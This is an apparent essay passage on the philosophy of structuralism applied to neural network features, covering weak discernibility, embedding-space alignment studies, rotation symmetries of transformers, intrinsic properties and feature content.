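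The standard counterexample is the pair of square roots of −1, *i* and −*i*. Replacing every complex number *a* + *ib* by *a* − *ib* swaps *i* and −*i* but preserves all sums and products, so no statement in terms of addition and multiplication distinguishes them. The structuralist seems forced to say that *i* = −*i*, which is absurd. Under the general definition in *Structuralism and the identity of indiscernibles* (Ketland, 2006), two elements of a structure are structurally indiscernible if some symmetry of the structure takes one to the other. By this definition *g*₁, *g*₂ and *g*₃ are indiscernible too. *Realistic structuralism's identity crisis* (Button, 2006) adds a more extreme case, the Euclidean plane, in which all the points are indiscernible.

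### Ladyman's reply

In 2005 Ladyman answered Burgess and Keränen with a weaker kind of difference. Two things are *weakly discernible* if they stand in some relation that neither has to itself. Adding *i* to −*i* gives 0, but adding either number to itself doesn't. So *i* and −*i* are two numbers, even though no description fits one and not the other. Simon Saunders had already used the idea for quantum particles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two electrons can be in a joint state in which their spins are opposite although neither has a definite spin. No electron has a spin opposite to its own, so there must be two.

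The reply works well for vectors. The squared distance between any two vectors *f* and *g* is

‖*f* − *g*‖² = *f* · *f* + *g* · *g* − 2(*f* · *g*),

and all three terms are in the Gram matrix. For *g*₁ and *g*₂ this comes to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Different vectors are always some distance apart, and no vector is at a distance from itself, so any two different vectors are weakly discernible. From the table alone, we can therefore work out how many different vectors there are.

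Ketland thinks the reply achieves less than it seems to, because "Adding *x* to *y* gives 0" is an equation, and equations already contain the notion of identity that Ladyman wanted to explain. Similarly, anyone who writes a Gram matrix with three rows has already counted three vectors. This matters if relations are supposed to make the vectors distinct, as an ontic structural realist might claim, but it matters less to an engineer, who can count the entries in a dictionary without a theory of what makes them distinct.

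Even weak discernibility fails in some structures. The simplest, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structuralism in the Philosophy of Mathematics*, is a graph with two points and no line between them. Each point has the same relations to the other as it has to itself. Leitgeb and Ladyman, in *Criteria of Identity and Structuralist Ontology*, accept such cases and conclude that only the structure itself accounts for the difference between its places. Button finds this suspicious and asks how we could know whether something is one object or three if no property or relation bears on the matter.

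A dictionary could contain a similar pair. Suppose two entries had exactly the same decoder vector. Each would have an inner product of 1 with itself and with the other, and both would have the same inner products with every other entry, so by geometry alone they would count as one feature. But they could still be active on different inputs. Since a feature here is a direction together with a strength on each input, they would then be two features with the same geometric profile, and we could tell them apart by the inputs that activate them.

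Ladyman's reply therefore doesn't save premise 3 if the profile contains only geometry. It shows that *g*₁, *g*₂ and *g*₃ are three vectors, but they still share a profile, and someone given one of them couldn't say which it was. *Identity and discernibility in philosophy and logic* (Ladyman, Linnebo and Pettigrew, 2012) proves a result that helps to explain why. Objects are weakly discernible in a language without names exactly when they are fully discernible once every object has a name. Weak discernibility is thus as good as ordinary discernibility for someone who already has the names, but the geometry doesn't supply them.

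### Adding an anchor

One response to the identity problem is to add a name to the structure. Mathematicians do this when they call one of the two square roots of −1 "*i*" and the other "−*i*". Shapiro, in *Identity, indiscernibility, and ante rem structuralism*, compares "*i*" to a parameter in a logical proof, where one says "let *a* be one of these" and continues without specifying which. He thinks mathematical objects need no deeper individuation.

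An anchored relation has the same effect on the symmetry of a set of features, but it isn't a stipulation. For example, a small network that plays rock, paper, scissors reads the opponent's move and outputs the move that beats it. The input "rock" activates *g*₁, "paper" activates *g*₂ and "scissors" activates *g*₃. A later layer rotates the activation by 120 degrees, so that *g*₁ becomes *g*₂, *g*₂ becomes *g*₃ and *g*₃ becomes *g*₁. The network then outputs the word for the new direction, so it answers "rock" with "paper".

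The three features have the same geometric profile. They also have the same causal profile inside the network, because the later layer turns each one into the next around the circle. The causal relations exclude some rearrangements. If we swapped *g*₂ and *g*₃ and left *g*₁ alone, the layer would turn the features in the wrong direction. But we could still move all three one place along the circle without changing any internal relation. So an engineer who examined every weight but never saw the words could describe the mechanism completely and still not know which feature stood for rock.

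One anchored relation is enough for her to tell which feature is which. Once she learns that *g*₁ is active on "rock", she can identify *g*₂ as the feature the later layer turns *g*₁ into, and *g*₃ as the remaining one. If she had only the geometry, this anchor would have picked out *g*₁ but left *g*₂ and *g*₃ interchangeable. Unlike the choice of which root to call *i*, the anchor could have been wrong. If *g*₁ were the feature for scissors, the network would respond differently to "rock".

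The anchor has to attach to the features of a particular network, not to the abstract pattern they exemplify. Button makes the corresponding point about Charles Parsons's suggestion that positions in a structure can be distinguished by their relations to the systems that have that structure. Swapping every *n* with −*n* is a symmetry of the integers with addition. Any collection of objects with this structure therefore has it in two ways, with the objects for *n* and −*n* exchanging roles, so relating the structure to the objects doesn't separate the two positions. In the same way, the abstract pattern of three equally related items fits *g*₁, *g*₂ and *g*₃ in six ways, so "rock" distinguishes one vector from the other two without distinguishing the three positions in the pattern.

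If the word vectors span the residual stream, the anchored profile alone is enough to identify a feature. Suppose that two vectors *f* and *g* in the residual stream have the same direct effect on the score of every word. Then *f* − *g* has an inner product of 0 with every word's vector. Only the zero vector is perpendicular to a set of vectors that spans the space, so *f* = *g*. Transformers usually have tens of thousands of words and word-pieces in their vocabularies and only a few thousand dimensions, so this condition is normally easy to meet. In the two-dimensional example, one word besides "umbrella" is enough. If "wet" has the vector (1, 0), then *f*₂ adds 0.6 to the score of "wet", so its first coordinate is 0.6. It adds 1.1 to the score of "umbrella", so its second coordinate is 0.8, since 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.1.

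Two features with the same effects on every word therefore have the same direction and norm. If they also have the same strength on every input, they are the same feature by the definition used here. So premise 3 is true of the full relational profile if the word vectors span the space.

This proof depends on words that we identify without consulting the network. Psillos (2004), in *The Structure, the Whole Structure and Nothing but the Structure?*, argues against ontic structural realists that we need a substantive non-structural assumption before we can speak of *the* structure of something. Using words as anchors looks like such an assumption.

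### Matching embedding spaces without shared texts

Anchors might be unnecessary in practice if real activation spaces are irregular enough. People can find Italy on an unlabelled map of Europe because no other country has that shape. Experiments on *embedding models* give some idea of how irregular real spaces are. These networks turn a whole text into one vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar directions. Two such models usually assign unrelated coordinates to the same text.

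Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated vectors from one model's space to another's without using any text embedded by both models. They took 64-token passages from a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers, embedded a million with one model and a million different ones with another, and trained a translator called vec2vec on the two sets of vectors. They trained it with three aims: a second network should be unable to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, a vector translated there and back should end up where it started, and translation should preserve the inner products between vectors, which make up the Gram matrix, as closely as possible.

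To test the translator, they embedded new passages with both models, translated one set, and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 vectors in the other space belonged to the same passage. A random guess would be right once in 8,192 tries. Three of their five text models were built on the same underlying network, BERT, and the spaces of those three were already so similar that leaving the vectors untranslated gave 99 to 100 per cent accuracy. Only the pairs built on different networks are a real test. For those, untranslated vectors scored 0, and Jha and colleagues obtained the following results:

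| Material | Candidates | Share matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| New passages of the same kind | 8,192 | 0.82 to 1.00 |
| Tweets | 800 | 0.53 to 1.00 |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 0.01 to 0.60 |
| Passages, from a text model to CLIP | 8,192 | 0.00 to 0.35 |
| Passages, from CLIP to a text model | 8,192 | 0.00 to 0.72 |

CLIP is a model trained on images as well as text. The translators in the second and third rows were trained only on the search queries and Wikipedia answers, which may explain why they did so badly on medical records.

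The first row is good evidence that these spaces have no exact symmetries. If a space had one, there would be at least two equally good ways to align it with the other, and training could not favour the right one. But the method was fragile. In a test with 15 random starting points for a pair of unrelated models, only 3 reached 80 per cent accuracy in the time allowed, and the figures in the table come from the best of several starts. When the researchers removed the requirement to preserve inner products, accuracy for one pair fell from 0.91 to 0.00. Removing the round-trip requirement had the same effect, so this result doesn't show that inner products matter most.

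A more direct attempt to use internal relations failed. Gromov–Wasserstein matching searches for the pairing of two sets of points that best preserves the distances within each set. Jha and colleagues made the task easier by using the same texts in both sets, so that a correct pairing existed. For models built on different networks, the method still matched almost no texts correctly. On average, it ranked the correct match between about 2,660th and 3,890th out of 8,192, compared with about 4,096th for random guessing. Either the distances don't contain enough information to match the texts, or the algorithm couldn't find the correct pairing.

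A later study, *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025), suggests that the search was the problem. Dar sorted each model's vectors into 20 clusters, scaled the cluster centres to length 1, and calculated their inner products, which form a small Gram matrix for each model. He then searched for the order of the second model's clusters that made the two matrices most alike. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, but a standard algorithm finds a good one within seconds. He repeated this 30 times, because single attempts were often partly wrong, and then described each text by its similarity to the matched centres. He treated texts with similar descriptions as approximate pairs, calculated a rotation from them, and refined it step by step.

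On the same five text models and the same kind of passages, Dar matched 96 to 100 per cent of texts for every pair of models. He used under 60,000 passages instead of two million, and each run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics processor. One pair required 30 clusters instead of 20, and an occasional run still settled on a worse solution with about 90 per cent accuracy. His results don't cover medical records or CLIP, where vec2vec did worst.

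Dar's success with something close to a pure rotation fits the theorem about Gram matrices. If two models gave the same texts exactly the same inner products, a rotation or reflection would carry one set of vectors exactly onto the other. The actual fit was loose. After the final step, the average cosine between a translated vector and its true counterpart was between 0.49 and 0.71, depending on the models, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 45 to 61 degrees. Dar warns that this understates the similarity of the original spaces, because he first subtracted the average vector, a large component that all texts share. The true counterpart was still usually the nearest of 8,192 candidates. Unrelated vectors in a 768-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular, so a rough resemblance between two profiles is enough to identify a text.

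Both methods use some outside information. In each, the two sets of texts come from the same collection, so the same topics occur in both sets with about the same frequency. A successful match only pairs the points of one space with the points of another. Jha and colleagues recovered some information from up to 80 per cent of a sample of company emails, given only the emails' vectors, but they needed a second model to supply the anchors, one into which they could feed texts they had chosen themselves.

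### Texts, words and features

These experiments matched whole texts, whereas earlier researchers had matched single words, for example to align the vocabularies of two languages. Dar explains that words are easier to match because a vocabulary is a fixed and fairly small list, most words have one counterpart in the other language, and common words tend to be common in both, so frequency gives a first clue. There is no complete list of texts, and a passage in one sample normally has no exact counterpart in the other, so he matched clusters first and averaged over 50 neighbours when he looked for pairs.

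A text or a word gives one point in the space, while a feature is one of the directions whose weighted sum makes up that point. A rotation could carry every text in one model exactly onto the same text in another. It would also carry every feature of the first model to some direction in the second, but the second model might not have a feature there. In the two-neuron layer, the activation (5, 4) was both 2*f*₁ + 5*f*₂ and 5*f*₁ + 4*f*₃. The same point could appear in two models, with *f*₂ as a component in one and *f*₃ in the other. Even dictionaries trained on the same model can divide up its activations differently. High accuracy in matching texts is therefore weak evidence that features have unique geometric profiles.

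Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, come closer to matching features. They used independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data vary independently. The method first rescales the space so that the cloud of vectors has the same spread in every direction, then uses the remaining irregularity in the cloud's shape to choose a set of axes. They found that each embedding combines a few interpretable axes, and that these axes stay consistent across languages, across training algorithms, and between words and images.

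This is some evidence that individual directions recur from one model to another. But in the rescaled space, the axes that the method finds are all perpendicular, so the inner product of any two is 0. Their geometric profiles are therefore identical, as in the layer where every feature had its own direction. Matching an axis for one language with an axis for another requires comparing how the words or images are distributed along each.

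## What the intrinsic nature of a feature could be

Premise 4 of the argument about features is that a full relational profile leaves nothing out, so anyone who rejects it should be able to name what is missing. Leaving aside what a feature represents, the four candidates are its coordinates, its length, the hardware that stores it, and a hidden nature like the one some philosophers think underlies everything in physics.

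### Duplicates

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) gives mass as an example of an intrinsic property and weight as an example of an extrinsic one. A body has its mass because of how it is in itself, but its weight also depends on what is nearby. David Lewis explained the difference in terms of duplicates, or perfect copies, which always share their intrinsic properties but can differ in extrinsic ones if their surroundings differ. A perfect copy of you on the Moon would have your mass but about a sixth of your weight.

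This definition is circular if a perfect copy is just a copy with the same intrinsic properties. In 1998 Rae Langton and Lewis tried to avoid the circularity. They first asked whether something could have the property if nothing else existed. Something could be a cube if nothing else existed, but it couldn't be six metres from a rhododendron. This test isn't enough, because being alone passes it but isn't intrinsic. They therefore required four things to be possible: having the property while alone, lacking it while alone, having it when other things exist, and lacking it when other things exist. Artificial combinations such as "a cube that is alone or a non-cube that is not alone" still pass, so Langton and Lewis also excluded properties that merely join more natural ones with "or", along with the negations of such properties. The remaining properties are *basic intrinsic*. Two things are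 duplicates if they share all their basic intrinsic properties, and a property is intrinsic if duplicates never differ in it.

Philosophers have found hard cases for this definition. Dan Marshall and Josh Parsons argued that it makes "being such that there is a cube" intrinsic, although a thing can have that property because of a cube somewhere else. Wilhelm, in *Intrinsicality and Entanglement*, argues that it has conflicting implications for entangled quantum particles. The definition is easier to apply to features. A direction can't exist without a space, so we have to copy a whole layer in a particular state. Suppose we copy a layer whose two neurons have the values 0.6 and 0.8, and put the copy into a different network. The values and the length of the vector, which is 1, stay the same. But the new network may have no feature along (1, 0), its later layers may respond differently, and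 the word that produced this state may be "piano" instead of "rain". Coordinates and length are therefore intrinsic to the layer's state, whereas causes, effects, links to words and inner products with other features are not.

Direction and norm are relational, as premise 2 says, but a relational property can also be intrinsic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is having longer legs than arms, which is a relation between parts of one body, so a duplicate of the body has it too. In the same way, the direction (0.6, 0.8) is a relation between the values of two neurons in one layer. Premise 2 therefore doesn't show that features lack intrinsic properties. Brian Weatherson has argued that no vector property is intrinsic, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this highly contentious. One can represent colours as vectors, for example, and still hold that colours are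 intrinsic to coloured things.

### Coordinates

If a feature's coordinates are intrinsic to the layer's state, they could be the nature that its profile leaves out. But they make little difference to the network. Suppose the residual stream is in the state (2, 1) and a later neuron reads it with weights (1, 3). The neuron's input is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. If we rotate the space clockwise by 90 degrees, every (*x*, *y*) becomes (*y*, −*x*). The state is then (1, −2) and the weights are (3, −1), so the input is still 1 × 3 + (−2) × (−1) = 5. Rotating only the state would have changed the input to 1 × 1 + (−2) × 3 = −5.

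Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that one can do this to an entire transformer, provided its normalisation steps treat all directions alike. One applies the same rotation or reflection to the input word vectors, every matrix and bias that writes to the residual stream, and every matrix that reads from it, including the one that scores the output words.

The proof follows an input through the network. The rotated word vectors put the stream into a rotated state, which normalisation rescales without changing its direction. The rotated reading matrices then cancel the rotation, as in the example, so the attention heads and neurons receive the same inputs as before and produce the same outputs. The rotated writing matrices add these outputs to the stream in rotated form. This repeats in every layer, and the output matrix finally cancels the rotation.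 Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) stress in *ARO* that the same rotation has to apply throughout the network, because all the layers add to one stream.

Earlier, we calculated the coordinates of *f*₂ from its effects on the scores of "wet" and "umbrella", but we also needed the coordinates of those two word vectors. If we rotate all the vectors together, their coordinates change but the scores stay the same. The relational profile is therefore enough to identify *f*₂ within a given network, but it doesn't determine which numbers the neurons hold.

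### Gains

The theorem assumes that normalisation treats all directions alike. It describes RMSNorm, which divides a state by the root mean square of its coordinates. Rotations preserve length, so we get the same result whether we rotate before or after dividing. In most models, however, RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by its own *gain*, a number the model learns in training.

Suppose the gains are 2 and 1. We can ignore the division because a rotation doesn't affect it. The state (2, 1) then reaches the neuron as (4, 1), and the neuron's input is 4 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 7. After the 90-degree turn, the state is (1, −2) and the weights are (3, −1). If the gains stay in place, the neuron receives (2, −2) and the input is 8. If we swap the gains along with the coordinates, it receives (1, −4) and the input is 7 again. But after a 45-degree turn, no pair of gains keeps the input the same for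 every state, because the original gains stretch the space along a line that is now diagonal, and one number per coordinate can stretch it only along the axes.

Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves more generally that if every coordinate has a different gain, the only exact symmetries that keep the gains as separate numbers are *signed permutations*, which reorder the coordinates and flip the signs of some of them. In two dimensions there are only eight of these, including the 90-degree turn. If two coordinates have equal gains at every normalisation step in the network, rotations that mix those two are also allowed. Sweeney looked for such pairs in five public models from the Llama, SmolLM2 and TinyLlama families and found none, although some single layers had many equal gains.

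We can restore the full symmetry by *folding* the gains into the weights, which means multiplying each weight by the gain on its coordinate and then setting the gain to 1. In the example, the weights (1, 3) become (2, 3), and the input is still 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 7. If we then rotate the state and the weights by 45 degrees, they become about (2.12, −0.71) and (3.54, 0.71), and the input is still 7. Many older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates from each one. This singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, but Ashkboos and colleagues show how to move the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices too.

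| Network | Exact symmetries of the residual stream |
|---|---|
| RMSNorm with no gains, or one gain for all coordinates | All rotations and reflections |
| RMSNorm with a different gain for each coordinate | Signed permutations |
| LayerNorm with a different gain for each coordinate | Permutations, with or without flipping every sign at once |
| Either kind after folding | All rotations and reflections |

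With RMSNorm, folding doesn't change the states of the residual stream, only the intermediate copy that the reading matrices receive. (Models that use one matrix for both input and output words need two after folding.) If a network with a separate gain step counts as a different mechanism from one without it, even when both give the same outputs, then the coordinates would matter to the original mechanism. But they would matter only because the gains act on them, and what acts on a state is part of its causal profile. In the example, the first axis is special because the normalisation step doubles whatever lies along it.

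### What a rotation changes

van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, compares this freedom to a gauge symmetry in physics, which is a redundancy in the mathematical description of a physical system. Physicists usually regard two descriptions that differ only by a gauge transformation as descriptions of the same situation. If that were also true here, coordinates would be artefacts of how we write things down and couldn't be anyone's hidden nature.

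The comparison fails here because a rotated network and the original are in different physical states. One machine stores 2 and 1 where the other stores 1 and −2, and an engineer can tell them apart by inspecting these values. The coordinates are therefore real properties of the layer, and on a strict reading of premise 4, they count as left over. A defender of the premise can reply that they are left over from the description of the layer, not of the feature.

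Researchers' practice supports this reply. If one rotates an SAE together with the network it was trained on, every feature keeps the same strength on every input, and nobody would say that the network had new features. Sweeney tested the opposite practice, identifying things by their coordinates. He used a standard method to find the ten coordinates that contributed most to the outputs of each of four language models, then applied a signed permutation to each model and repeated the method. The outputs stayed the same apart from tiny rounding errors, but the new lists had no entries in common with the old ones. When he converted the new lists back to the original coordinates, all ten entries matched.

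*Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026) uses the same freedom to let someone run a model on a company's server without revealing their text. A server that receives ordinary word vectors can identify the words by looking the vectors up in the model's public table. The user therefore applies a secret rotation to the vectors and the weights, and the server computes with the rotated versions. To make this exact, Yukhimchuk and colleagues replaced the separate gains with a single gain per normalisation step. After fine-tuning, the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was at most 0.4 per cent higher. An attacker who looked up the unrotated vectors had the right word among the ten nearest more than 35 per cent of the time, while the best attack on the rotated vectors succeeded at most 1.3 per cent of the time. The coordinates had revealed the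 words only in combination with the table. The server could still see the lengths of the vectors and the distances between them, and Yukhimchuk and colleagues warn that these may help an attacker.

### Training and rounding

Coordinates do make a difference while a network is learning. Adam, the usual training algorithm, scales the adjustment to each weight separately. The gradient is the direction in which the error increases fastest, and Adam's first step moves each weight by about the same amount whether its component of the gradient is large or small, unless that component is zero. If the gradient is (3, 4), Adam moves in the direction (−1, −1). If we rotate the space so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves directly opposite the gradient. Plain gradient descent does that in both cases.

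Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, shows that Adam respects signed permutations but not other rotations. He trained copies of a transformer that initially differed only by rotations inside their attention heads. Under plain gradient descent, the copies stayed the same except for those rotations and numerical noise. Under Adam, they separated at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine where the heads attend were 56 per cent apart. His experiment didn't involve the residual stream, but the same arithmetic applies there.

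So the axes can influence which network training produces, even if one can rotate the finished network without changing what it does. For example, *S2D* (2026) describes how models trained with Adam develop a few coordinates with extremely large values, which disappear after a suitable rotation with no loss of performance. If we count a feature's training history as part of what it is, the coordinates are part of that history. But their role depends on their relation to Adam, and an algorithm that treated all directions alike would give them no role.

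Rounding also gives the coordinates some influence. A computer stores only a limited number of digits, so the theorem is exact only for ideal arithmetic. At ordinary 32-bit precision the effect is tiny. When Sweeney applied random symmetries to seven models, no output score changed by more than about 0.0001. Cruder rounding has a larger effect. If the machine in the folded example rounds the state to whole numbers, it stores (2, 1) exactly and gets 7. After the 45-degree turn, it rounds (2.12, −0.71) to (2, −1) and gets about 6.4. Engineers make use of this effect to run models with very few digits. *QuaRot* (2024), for example, rotates models to remove outliers before rounding to four bits. In such a network, a feature's coordinates affect the output, so a full causal profile would have to include how they round.

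### Whether length is absolute

If a feature vector has length 3 and the feature's strength on some input is 2, the feature contributes a vector of length 6 to the activation. A unit vector in the same direction with strength 6 contributes the same vector. Only the product of length and strength affects the layer's state, which is why the makers of an SAE can fix every decoder vector at length 1. The length of the contribution, however, is not a matter of convention. An engineer can calculate it from the values of the neurons, and it would be the same in a duplicate of the layer.

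RMSNorm makes even this length less important than it looks. The root mean square of (2, 1) is about 1.58, so RMSNorm turns (2, 1) into (1.26, 0.63). It turns (20, 10) into the same vector. If we double the input word vectors and everything the layers write to the stream, every state of the stream doubles, but every reading matrix receives the same input as before, so the network's outputs don't change. Unlike most rotations, this doubling causes no rounding errors, because it changes only the exponent of each floating-point number.

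There is one small exception. To avoid dividing by zero, RMSNorm adds a tiny constant ε before it takes the square root. In the version that Yukhimchuk and colleagues use, it divides by

√(‖*x*‖² + ε),

leaving aside a fixed factor. This makes the length of *x* matter slightly, especially if *x* is very short. But if we multiply ε by 4 when we double the stream, the symmetry is exact again.

One might conclude that only ratios of length are real, which resembles a view about physical quantities that Shamik Dasgupta defended in 2013. According to *absolutism*, each body has a mass of its own, and one body is twice as massive as another because of the masses they have. According to *comparativism*, which Dasgupta prefers, the ratios are fundamental and there are no further facts about how massive each body is. His main argument is that nobody could detect absolute masses. If everything became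 twice as massive, all the ratios would stay the same, and so would the readings on all our scales. He concludes that we should do without absolute masses, just as most physicists do without absolute velocity.

Absolutists reply that doubling every mass would make a detectable difference. David Baker's example is a projectile that leaves a planet at 1.2 times the escape velocity. In Newton's theory, escape velocity is proportional to the square root of the planet's mass. If all masses doubled, the escape velocity would rise by a factor of about 1.41, and the same projectile would fall back. The mass ratios, distances and starting speeds would be the same, but the outcomes would differ. Comparativists can answer that halving the gravitational constant would restore the original outcome. Absolutists will say that this changes the laws.

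We can construct the same dispute inside a network. Suppose a word puts the stream into the state (2, 1), and the first layer then adds (0, 1), which gives (2, 2). If we double only the word's vector, the layer still adds (0, 1), because RMSNorm gives it the same input as before. The result is (4, 3), which points in a different direction from (2, 2), so later layers will respond differently. An absolutist could say this shows that the length of the word's vector matters. But if we also double what the layer adds, we get (4, 4), which has the original direction. The change in direction therefore depended on the length of the word's vector relative to the length of another vector in the same space.

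This makes comparativism more plausible for features than for mass. In Baker's example, the comparativist has to appeal to the gravitational constant, which isn't a mass. In the network, she only needs to compare lengths with lengths (and with ε, which sets a very small length). Dasgupta's argument from undetectability doesn't apply to features, however, because an engineer can read the absolute values. Those values must exist, since the machine stores 4 and 3 and never stores their ratio. But absolute lengths make no difference to what the network computes, so a feature's geometric profile should contain ratios of norms instead of the norms themselves. Otherwise, two networks that differ only in overall scale would have features with different profiles for no good reason.

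### Hardware

The numbers in a network have to be stored physically. In a computer's main memory, each binary digit is usually a charge on a tiny capacitor. These charges pass the duplication test better than coordinates do, because a perfect copy of the memory cells would have the same charges even in a different machine. But a copy of the cells that store a 2 might not store a 2 in that machine. The 32 digits that represent 2 in the usual floating-point format represent 1,073,741,824 if the machine treats them as a whole number. So even the value of a neuron depends on the circuits that read it.

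The electric charges that store a feature's numbers are a poor candidate for its intrinsic nature, because the same feature can occur without them. During a single computation, a number may begin as charges in main memory and continue as voltages in loops of transistors in the processor. The next time someone runs the model, the number may be in other memory cells or on another make of chip. A person could also do the whole calculation on paper. If the feature for rain is present in all these cases, then it isn't any particular kind of charge. Each occurrence of the feature does have its own physical nature, but including that in the nature of the feature is like including the ink in each copy in the nature of a novel.

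Frank Jackson worries that if natures were purely relational, it would be a mystery what stands in the relations. The hardware helps with this worry for a network, because the memory cells and circuits stand in the relations, and an engineer can describe them without mentioning features. A description of a feature can therefore be purely relational even if not everything in the world is.

### Natures that nobody could know

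An engineer can find out all of this, so none of it can be the hidden nature that an epistemic structural realist needs. Some philosophers think that physical things have natures we can never discover. Langton (2011), in *Reply to Lorne Falkenstein*, attributes this view to Kant. On her reading, our ignorance of things in themselves is ignorance of their intrinsic properties. We learn about things through their powers to affect us, and she takes Kant to hold that these powers don't follow from the things' intrinsic properties. She calls this "humility" and distinguishes it from idealism, because the intrinsic properties are real even though we can't know them. Jackson reached a similar conclusion about modern physics, which he thinks describes only what things do and how they are related.

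Lewis had a different argument, which starts from a complete and true final theory of physics. Such a theory assigns a role to each fundamental property. For example, one property fills the charge role by making like particles repel each other, and another fills the mass role by making bodies resist acceleration. Frank Ramsey had shown how to rewrite a theory to state only that some properties or other fill these roles. If the properties that fill the charge and mass roles were swapped, everything we could observe would be the same. Lewis concluded that we can't know which property fills which role. Leuenberger (2010), in *Humility and Constraints on O-Language*, sums up the result as irremediable ignorance of what the fundamental properties are.

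The argument has several critics. Sydney Shoemaker thinks a property's causal powers are essential to it, which would make the imagined swap impossible. Leuenberger objects that, whatever we think about properties or knowledge, Lewis relies on an implausible assumption about the language in which we state our evidence. Ann Whittle thinks Lewis sets too high a standard for identifying a property. If charge is whatever makes like particles repel, perhaps we know what it is. *A partial defense of Ramseyan humility* replies that there is also a legitimate sense of "identify" in which knowing this isn't enough.

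One can actually carry out Lewis's swap in a network. In Sweeney's example, two networks compute exactly the same function, but coordinate 17 of one is minus coordinate 203 of the other. Someone who knew only the inputs and outputs, or only the abstract pattern of the computation, couldn't tell which coordinate had which role. But an engineer can tell the two arrangements apart by inspecting both files, so she can identify the occupants of the roles even in Lewis's demanding sense. We therefore know what is behind the roles in a network, and exchanging it for something else makes no difference to the computation, whereas in physics the nature behind the roles is supposed to matter but remain unknown.

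Langton or Jackson could reply that the engineer has only moved the problem down a level. She knows a memory cell's state by its effects on other circuits, and through them on her screen, just as a physicist knows an electron's charge by its effects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Humility Regarding Intrinsic Properties* explains that Langton distinguishes *comparatively* intrinsic properties, which consist of causal or structural properties, from *absolutely* intrinsic ones, which don't. Langton claims only that we are ignorant of the absolutely intrinsic kind. The arrangement of charges in a memory cell is at best comparatively intrinsic, and if charge itself has a hidden nature, reading the cell won't reveal it.

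This reply seems correct, but it doesn't give features a hidden nature of their own. Whatever charge is in itself, it is presumably the same in the cells that store the rain feature, the cells that store the piano feature, the rest of the computer, and the table underneath it. Such a nature couldn't explain what makes one feature different from another, and a feature could survive a move to hardware that used something other than charge. If Langton and Lewis are right, we are all ignorant of something about electrons, including anyone who knew every relation of the rain feature.

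## Whether a feature's content is part of its profile

A researcher who looks up a feature in a dictionary usually wants to know what it stands for. If it stands for rain, that fact is a much better candidate for what the feature's profile leaves out than its coordinates or the charges that store them. Whether the profile does leave it out depends on what makes the feature stand for rain, and philosophers have given at least three answers to that question.

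### Vehicles and contents

Philosophers call the thing that does the representing the *vehicle* and what it represents the *content*. The lines on a map are vehicles, and the roads are their content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* uses this distinction to separate the two senses of "feature". As defined here, a feature is a vehicle.

An activation pattern can be moved from one network to another without keeping its content. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports inserting a pattern from one language model, Qwen2, into another, Phi-3. Compared with a control, this moved Phi-3's output measurably towards the neighbourhood of the original input. But when Phi-3 wrote freely, the content of its text diverged from the original. The result covers only one pair of models, but we would expect it if a pattern's content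 depends on what the rest of the network does with it.

A quick defence of premise 4 is that content is no more part of a feature than Paris is part of a map of France. This is correct under the definition, but it makes the argument much less interesting, because someone could then know a feature completely without knowing that it stands for rain. It is more useful to ask whether the profile *determines* the content, or whether two features with the same profile could represent different things.

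*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) explains that most theories of content combine two conditions. The vehicle must carry information about what it represents, and the system must use that information in a way that suits the content. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) discusses a feature in Anthropic's model Claude that responds to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When researchers amplified the feature, Claude talked obsessively about the bridge. So the feature seems to meet both conditions, except that other bridges can activate it too.

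The feature may represent the Golden Gate Bridge and sometimes be wrong, or it may represent a wider class of bridges and always be right. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use the example of a brain state that is usually caused by dogs but can also be caused by a horse in poor light. If the state represented whatever causes it, it would represent dogs or badly lit horses, and it could never be wrong. A theory of content therefore has to do more than list causes, because it must allow for error.

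### Content as a role in the network

According to *conceptual-role semantics*, a state has its content because of its role among the system's other states. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defended this view for language models in 2022. They pointed out that "perpetual motion machine" means something although no such machines exist, so its meaning can't come from contact with them. It comes from connections to other concepts, such as energy and friction, and a model can learn those connections from text.

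*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod 2026) applies a related view to dictionary features. It argues that features are meaningful units alongside words, not parts of word meanings, and that both can get their meaning from how close they are to one another. On the rival view, features are atoms of meaning, so "king" might be *royal* plus *masculine* plus *leader*. Grindrod tests this rival view on the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, using a published dictionary for a very small model. Only four features contribute noticeably. One responds to forms of "grow" and another to words ending in "-ing". A third seems to respond to first-person contexts and the passage of time, and the fourth to verbs about parts of the body. The "grow" feature supplies nearly all the meaning, and the others mostly describe grammar and context.

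If this is right, the geometric and causal profiles already include a feature's content. But geometry alone can't determine that content. Every direction in activation space, including the one halfway between a feature for Helen Keller and one for Jane Goodall, has some inner product with every feature. Grindrod doubts that this halfway direction means anything, and concludes from such cases that meanings are at least partly discrete although the space is continuous. If so, something other than position must distinguish the meaningful directions, and the obvious candidate is the network's use of them.

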